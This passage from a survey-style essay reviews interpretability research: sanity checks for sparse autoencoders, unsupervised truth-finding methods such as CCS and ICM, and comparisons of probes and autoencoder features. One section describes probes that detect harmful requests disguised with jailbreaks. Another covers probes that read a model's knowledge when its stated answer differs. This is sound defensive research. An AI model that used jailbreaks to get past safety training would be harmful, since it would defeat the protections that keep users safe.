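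In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72.

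These figures somewhat overstate how well the random baselines perform. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, so the second version could still learn a good deal. The version with fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and scored at most 0.62 for changing facts. But it matched a trained autoencoder at detecting concepts in one setting, where both scored 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance.

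Comparing runs would probably have exposed these baselines. Suppose the directions in two runs start at unrelated random values and move as far as allowed towards the same concept. Each direction ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the concept, but their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that the directions in ordinary autoencoders stay near their random starting values during training, which may be one reason seeds matter so much.

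The same paper reports a test on artificial data with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

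In Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, existing autoencoders did well when dictionaries were small and features about equally common, and badly otherwise. With equally common features, for example, TopK's average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 for a dictionary of 3,072 to 0.18 for one of 12,288, which is little better than chance. The new method recovered almost everything in all 16 settings. So at least some of the failures come from how autoencoders are trained and do not show that sparsity is too weak an assumption.

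*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to treat a set of features as "one valid approximate decomposition". Choi and colleagues' results illustrate why both are needed. When they made the dictionary for CLIP four times as large, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders kept an almost identical feature for golden retrievers, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. The new method, which was more consistent between seeds, replaced its retriever feature with six narrower ones for attributes such as fur, tails and muzzle shape.

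## Why a recovered feature need not be the concept one wants

Even if a method returned the same features in every run, and each one tracked something real about the inputs, they might not include the feature a person was looking for. This is because there are a great many correct ways to sort any collection of things. Two different descriptions of a golden retriever, for example, can both be right.

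### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that logic alone gives no reason to sort things one way rather than another. People call this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. Suppose the world contains only a duckling and two swans, A and B. A property is defined by the group of objects that have it, and any group counts. Each object is either in a group or outside it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, including the empty one.

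| Pair | Groups that contain both |
|---|---|
| Swan A and swan B | {A, B} and {A, B, duckling} |
| Swan A and the duckling | {A, duckling} and {A, B, duckling} |
| Swan B and the duckling | {B, duckling} and {A, B, duckling} |

Every pair shares exactly two properties, so by this count the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. The same is true with more objects, because n objects form 2ⁿ groups and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

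Saying that "being a swan" is a real property and "being either swan A or the duckling" is not means giving some groups more weight than others. If {A, B} counts three times, the swans share four properties and the other pairs still share two. Logic doesn't supply these weights, and people change them to suit the purpose. For example, if stripes count for enough, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

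A trained network is not neutral, because its activations already place some inputs closer together than others. An extraction method adds further preferences, such as sparsity. In practice, it matters whether the resulting weighting of attributes agrees with that of the person who wants the explanation.

### Searching for truth by its logic

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with the concept of truth. A language model can produce text that conflicts with information encoded in its weights, for example because it has learned to repeat common misconceptions. Researchers call this information the model's knowledge for short, and want to read it directly from the activations. Labels are a particular problem here because people can't supply them for questions that nobody can answer.

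Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to look for truth by its logical structure. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a language model to behave like this. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation for each.
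2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
3. Train a linear classifier that turns the two activations into numbers between 0 and 1, called p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement.
4. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

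The training in step 3 uses no labels. It minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, and the answer is "yes" because the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85, which is above 0.5. The objective doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

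Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that were answered wrongly. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS had apparently found something other than what the model was about to write.

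### Any grouping satisfies the objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective doesn't favour truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and consider a classifier with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms become

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The classifier therefore minimizes the objective, and its answer to every question is h.

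For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal. The classifier then gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?". Its answers to each question are perfectly consistent and confident, but they don't depend on which answer is true. A thousand questions allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, all with the same perfect score, just as every grouping counts equally in Watanabe's theorem.

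A second theorem covers classifiers that are not fully certain. Any classifier can be made to match any other set of answers by replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The sum is still 0.1 away from 1, and the most extreme number is still 0.1 away from 0 or 1. If the objective treats 0 and 1 alike, which the original version did not quite do, its value stays the same.

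Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, and it has a similar limit. They prove that the rival classifiers exist, but a linear classifier may be unable to express them. The animal classifier has to respond to "mentions an animal" if the statement ends in "Yes" and to the reverse if it ends in "No", and the activations may have no direction for that combination. Truth is also such a combination, since a statement is true if its last word matches the right answer. But representing truth is obviously useful to a language model, and representing the animal combination may not be, so Burns and colleagues could still have been right in practice.

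### What the search finds instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant feature could mislead CCS. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each was positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random seeds, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA and k-means clustering, two standard methods that don't use logical consistency, also found the random words.

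A more realistic distraction was a character's opinion. The researchers described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and inserted a randomly chosen verdict from her into each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of another model trained further to follow instructions, a single mention of her opinion did not produce this pattern, but about five mentions did.

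In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she never gave an opinion on the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the answer Alice would give, while PCA and k-means mostly still found the correct topic.

A classifier trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but CCS picked out whichever feature was most prominent. Its logical terms seem to have contributed little, because its answers agreed with those of PCA far more often than their accuracies alone would explain. According to an analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite, PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

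More logical constraints would exclude some rival features. For example, requiring that nothing be classified as both a mammal and a reptile rules out a classifier that outputs "yes" for every question about animals. But a coherent character's beliefs are logically consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a language model needs to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people to predict what they write, and that a better logical test would accept all of these. They also point out that the "Alice" feature might represent only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion.

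*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's averages, which should remove a prominent but distracting feature such as "Banana". But the most prominent feature left may not be knowledge either.

The design of the pairs can also bring in supervision unnoticed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, subtracts their activations, and takes the direction v along which the differences d are largest, as measured by the sum of (d · v)² over all pairs. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair only changes the sign of d, so scrambling the labels within pairs leaves the direction unchanged. Given the pairs, the method needs labels only for one final choice of sign. But whoever writes the pairs has to know which facts are true, and for this reason the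 paper does not call the method unsupervised. CCS requires less knowledge, since anyone can attach both "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the whole language model as a guide. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives each set of labels the score

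U = α × P − I

where P is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two. Without I, labelling everything "true" could score very well.

Suppose one statement is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it. If a model sees the first labelled "true", it will predict the same label for the second, so labelling both "true" scores higher than labelling only one of them that way. Large datasets have too many combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises.

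The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels and on labels from people or from the dataset itself.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are solutions to maths problems correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Are answers to misleading questions true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

In the last row, the supplied labels came from single annotators, and ICM did better. ICM was also about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues trained a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet with ICM's labels in place of human judgments. On average, it matched the version trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

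Wen and colleagues then designed a task to defeat the method. They supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked a model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method cannot find a concept unless it is "salient" to the model. But the model can surely recognise a poem that mentions the sun. The prompt did not indicate that "better" referred to the sun, whereas the prompts for the successful tasks had named the concept, such as "helpful and harmless". ICM replaces labels on examples, but someone still has to specify the concept in terms that the model already associates with it.

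Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision is already in the pretrained model. In Watanabe's terms, training on human text has supplied the weights. They study a close relative of ICM's objective, the probability that the model assigns jointly to a whole set of answers. A set with probability 2⁻²⁰ takes 20 bits to describe in a code based on that model, so maximising the probability means choosing the answers with the shortest description. They prove that among rules of this kind, the best guarantee comes from the model that most closely approximates the process behind the correct answers.

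This explanation fits the results in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026). They used ICM to infer how people in a particular country, or supporters of a particular party, would answer survey questions. A model that saw examples with these inferred answers predicted the national majority's view on other questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had real survey answers. It did about eight percentage points worse when the answers in the examples were equally accurate but less coherent.

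The same questions have different right answers for Turkey and Brazil, so the name of the country selected them, which coherence alone couldn't have done. Compared with simply asking the model, this approach improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, gave no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions worse for Brazil. For groups that are rare in the training text, Mahbub and colleagues recommend asking people the questions on which the model is least certain. A few human answers to those questions helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary ones.

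### Easy and hard tests

Some of ICM's success may come from easy tests. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried much simpler methods on the same datasets. Showing a model a few randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Even random labels evidently help by showing the model what kind of task it faces. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

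Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the data about helpful responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the test with misleading questions leaked information about the correct labels, because the check for contradictions used them. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that isn't a national capital, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset marks all four as wrong, so the check required them to have the same label. A model that labels London as wrong because it is a capital then also matches the dataset on Saint Petersburg, without having to judge that answer. This casts doubt on the 90.9% in the table, though not on the other two results.

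Several of the same researchers then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), using data in which another feature was likely to be more prominent than the desired concept. One dataset contained political comments with two unrelated labels, for factual correctness and for political leaning. The methods found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly all of them still agreed more with the political leaning labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Likewise, most methods labelled online comments by toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit content.

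Some of the classifiers that failed had been trained on labels for an easier task, comparing numbers, in the hope that they would learn truth in general. Averaging many different classifiers helped in some tests but not others. The experiments on prominence used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, and a more capable model might follow the prompt better. But Wen and colleagues' test with poems used a model almost nine times as large.

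The unsupervised methods also performed poorly when the concept was rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method correctly ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The classifier trained on number comparisons reached 87% on the larger of the two models. In practice, people would use unsupervised methods because they have no labels for the task, so they might not notice that a method had found the wrong concept.

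### The case for shared concepts

Political leaning and toxicity were the wrong answers in these tests, but both are human concepts. This is weak evidence that networks and people give similar weight to the same concepts, because the researchers chose datasets that contained these two. Some theorists think there is a general reason why networks and people would agree.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on the rest of a machine depends almost entirely on its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that very different minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones. He argues that such summaries must often exist, or science couldn't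 work as it does.

If he is right, some of Watanabe's groupings are more useful than others for making predictions. Sorting gases by temperature helps predict what they will do far more than sorting them by the exact position of one molecule. This doesn't refute the theorem, because favoring groupings that are useful for prediction is also a weighting, though one that many learners share.

*Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's work, formally proves several of his theoretical results but criticises his research programme's progress and methods. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that when systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, comparing concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, agreement between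 systems can be real and useful, yet disappear when architecture or training changes.

### Whether networks converge

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a similar claim about neural networks. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images and text are different projections of one underlying reality, and models converge on a common representation of it as they grow and improve. The evidence is that more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if one was trained on images and the other on text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

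One common measure is the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in two models. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned these scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they found that larger models and combining comparisons over many layers can both inflate similarity. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the score obtained after shuffling the inputs, so that the two models no longer saw matching pairs. After this correction, CKA and similar measures largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. Bigger models therefore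 agree more about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart the inputs are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the growth of CKA can vanish because of how the correction treats the highest score among many layers. They conclude that convergence of the whole pattern is still an open question. They also note that neighbour overlap is a weak criterion, so evidence of it can't establish the much stronger claim of a common representation.

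*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. But random networks may be similar because they pass on the structure of their input, as in the earlier experiments with random transformers. Some of the similarity between trained models could therefore still come from what they learned, even though the total is lower. The models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

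### What convergence would leave open

Even if the strongest version is true and all capable models end up with the same pattern of similarities, that pattern wouldn't identify individual features. In an earlier example, one network represented the size s and brightness b of a spot of light, and another represented s + b and s − b. Every distance in the second network is √2 times the corresponding distance in the first, so each point has the same nearest neighbours in both, and their CKA score would also be perfect.

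Agreement between models would not imply agreement with people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between two representations doesn't determine what either is about, and that one has to look at how a system uses them. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* adds that current models learn from a world that people have measured and described at a human scale. That makes these models more likely to share human concepts, but there is less reason to expect the same of a system that learns mainly from, say, raw telescope data.

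Convergence helps most by narrowing the search. Suppose extraction has produced 16,384 features, each active for half of the inputs, and one of them is exactly the concept someone wants. A feature unrelated to that concept has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching 20 labels. The expected number of wrong features that match all 20 is about 0.016, so 20 labelled examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one.

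However, natural concepts are often related. Truth and the opinion of a well-informed person are both useful for a language model to represent, and nothing in either hypothesis favours one over the other. If Alice is right 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that she is right on all of 20 randomly chosen examples, in which case the labels fit her opinion as well as the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers train a probe only on examples where the truth coincides with the answer the model was told to give. Adding more examples of this kind, even thousands, wouldn't help distinguish the two, although a probe could read the truth from the activations. Researchers would need at least one labelled example on which the two differ.

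## Predefined labels and automatic discovery compared

One well-chosen labelled example can distinguish the correct answer from one that merely coincides with it, but only if somebody has thought of both. People who label examples decide in advance which distinctions to look for, whereas a discovery method can return one that nobody had considered. In recent comparisons by several groups on the same tasks, labels mostly worked better when the concept was known beforehand, and discovery had its best results when it wasn't.

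### Directions and bottlenecks from labelled examples

TCAV, the method from Kim and colleagues, compares labelled pictures with random ones to find a direction v of length 1 for a concept such as "striped". It then calculates how fast the network's score h for "zebra" would change if the activation a moved slightly along v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how much the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient for one picture is (0.5, −1, 0.2) and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with different random pictures and reject a concept if its scores look no different from those of directions trained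 on random pictures alone.

TCAV examines a network that already exists. A concept bottleneck model instead has the concepts built into it. In the notation of Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, the model first turns an activation into concept scores ĉ and then turns those into class probabilities ŷ:

ĉ = σ(W_c a + b_c)

ŷ = softmax(W_y ĉ + b_y)

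The function σ maps each score to between 0 and 1, and softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises the error on the classes plus λ times the error on the concept labels, either learning both together or learning the concepts first and the classes afterwards. The decision depends only on the concept scores, so if the model scores "striped" at 0.1 for an obviously striped animal, a person can change the score to 1 and get a new decision.

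This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a model that learns concepts and classes together can score "striped" at 0.90 for zebras and 0.97 for striped shirts. A reader would interpret both scores as "striped", but the last layer can use the difference to choose the class. A larger λ reduces this effect but usually lowers class accuracy somewhat.

### Concepts cut out of pictures

ACE, from Ghorbani and colleagues, was an early attempt to run TCAV's test without concept labels. It cuts pictures into segments of several sizes, so that one may contain a patch of fur, a wheel or most of an animal. It then enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, records the network's activations, and groups the segments by those activations. After discarding segments that fit their group badly, it computes a TCAV score for each group as if a person had collected the examples. Using this method,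 Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball to a network's recognition of basketball pictures. Somebody writing a list of concepts to test would surely have included the ball, but might not have thought of the jerseys.

ACE's own assumptions are easier to see when it is written as a dictionary method. Rocchi and colleagues describe most discovery methods as rebuilding the activations A from scores Z and directions D, so that A ≈ ZD, with different restrictions on Z and D. In ACE, every segment belongs to exactly one group, so each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This means a segment of striped orange fur cannot count towards both "striped" and "orange". A concept without an outline, such as darkness, is also hard to cut out of a picture. Later methods relaxed these restrictions.

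### What labels leave out

Labels are expensive if people have to supply them. The bird dataset from the earlier experiment has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million yes-or-no values. Labeling them at one second each would take roughly 1,000 hours. Labels from a language model are much cheaper. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a model write examples with and without a given concept for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. At that price, cost is no longer a strong argument for automatic discovery, although someone still has to name the concept.

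Labels can also reproduce the habits of whoever supplied them. CoLA, an established dataset, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. In an earlier check with native speakers, the figure was 13%. One feature of a sparse autoencoder seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. On the sentences with disputed labels, it agreed with the majority verdict more often than a classifier trained on all the labels did, presumably because the classifier had learned some of the dataset's mistakes. The researchers had used the same labels to choose the feature, but a single feature has less freedom to fit errors.

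Labels are often missing, too. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen use the tags that people give their own questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A question about applying for a PhD may mention Europe but lack the "Europe" tag because Europe isn't its main topic. A probe trained on such tags learns to detect questions that are mainly about Europe rather than all questions that mention it.

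The last problem with probes is that they can detect information the network doesn't use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which even a successful intervention is misleading. In a simplified version, each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second is 0 for every normal input, but the output depends on it alone. The direction (1, 1)/√2 then detects the concept perfectly. If we take an input without the concept and replace its component along this direction with the component from an input that has the concept, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second number changed, even though the network doesn't use the number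 that encodes the concept.

The edit has only activated a route that is normally dormant, which makes the network appear to use the concept. TCAV would give the same wrong result with this direction, since S would be 0.71 for every input. With the direction (1, 0), S would correctly be 0. Both directions classify all the labelled examples correctly, so the labels don't determine which to use. Ordinary training would probably return (1, 0) because it favours the smallest weights, but this preference is again an inductive bias.

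### Detecting concepts that somebody has named

Automatic discovery should help even when the concept is already known. If a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, a classifier needs only a few of them, so scarce or faulty labels should harm it less than they would a classifier that uses thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page.

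For each text, the researchers recorded the activation of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token. The ordinary probes were five kinds of classifier trained directly on these activations. For the sparse-autoencoder probe, the researchers converted each activation into features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a classifier to those. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe.

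With many autoencoders to try, one of them is likely to score best on any given task by luck. To account for this, the researchers picked a method for each task by its score on validation examples, then tested it on new ones. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes made the average test result slightly worse.

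The researchers then made the tasks harder. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes didn't help by a meaningful amount on average in any of these conditions. They also generalised worse on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which nobody could have predicted from its English examples.

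An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each feature's highest value over a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the autoencoder probe won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong alternative.

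Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused on one practically important task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with "jailbreaks", texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

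The autoencoder's features generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe, which had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. This was unexpected, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

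Some of the loss comes from the reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the further training. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the relevant concepts or whether "harmful intent" is too loose a notion to be a combination of a few concepts. If the notion is too loose, the features may describe the model accurately and still be the wrong tool. Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but stressed that they didn't consider them useless.

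### Detecting a concept and producing it

Besides detecting concepts, people want to steer a model, which means changing its activations so that its text includes a given concept. Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from published descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, so every concept should have had a matching feature.

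For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets a zero overall, so one that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question gets a zero.

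| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
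| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Most of the autoencoder's failure at detection came from choosing features by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead, the autoencoder's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. The dictionary therefore contained much better features for these concepts than the ones chosen by description. However, counting words did about as well, probably because the language model that wrote the examples used telltale words, so the test can't show that these features capture anything subtle.

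The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose that an activation is s(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something unrelated. The weights (1, −1) give s exactly, because n cancels out, so a good probe will find them. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises s by 2 and also lowers n by 1. If n has the same average in texts with and without the concept, the difference between their average activations points along (1, 0), so adding it changes only s. The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for steering it, even when the labels are perfect.

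### Comparisons from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on poor descriptions. They matched features from Gemma Scope to tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag. They also removed features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. For several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's level in *AxBench*, though it remained below prompting. Filtering by effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features that predicted a tag well usually also influenced the text in the expected way.

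The two results aren't fully comparable. Wu and colleagues started with 500 concepts and had to steer towards each of them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that one can find such a feature for any concept one needs. Prompting also worked better with their simpler tags. The improvement depended on labels that people supplied, so the result is as much a success for labels as for discovery.

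Better dictionaries have made less difference. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs and found no statistically significant improvement with newer ones. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats earlier autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improves only marginally on them on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies in October 2026, report an even larger gap when steering a Llama model towards a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the autoencoder.

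They also point out that a feature's value depends on the task. Removing the features for language identity improves a system that searches documents in many languages, but one would strengthen those same features to make a model answer in Italian. An average over tasks is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

All of these tests start with a concept someone has already chosen. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, so the more natural test of automatic discovery is whether it finds useful concepts that nobody had listed.

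Chess is a useful test case because the best programs play better than any person and may use ideas that people lack. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that illustrated those concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that such concepts can concern a sequence of positions rather than a single one, and that a linear probe can still find them by considering the best line of play. Nobody had to label positions with the names of concepts, but the program's evaluation of moves as good or bad supplied a contrast. The sample was small, but studies in this field rarely show that people learned something from an extracted concept.

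In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva and colleagues (2025) look for concepts in text that predict an outcome, such as which headlines readers click on. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers with an existing model, and use a sparse autoencoder to turn that list into features.
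2. Select the few features that best predict the outcome, for example with a regression that gives most features a weight of zero.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate a selected feature and texts that don't activate it, and ask what distinguishes them.

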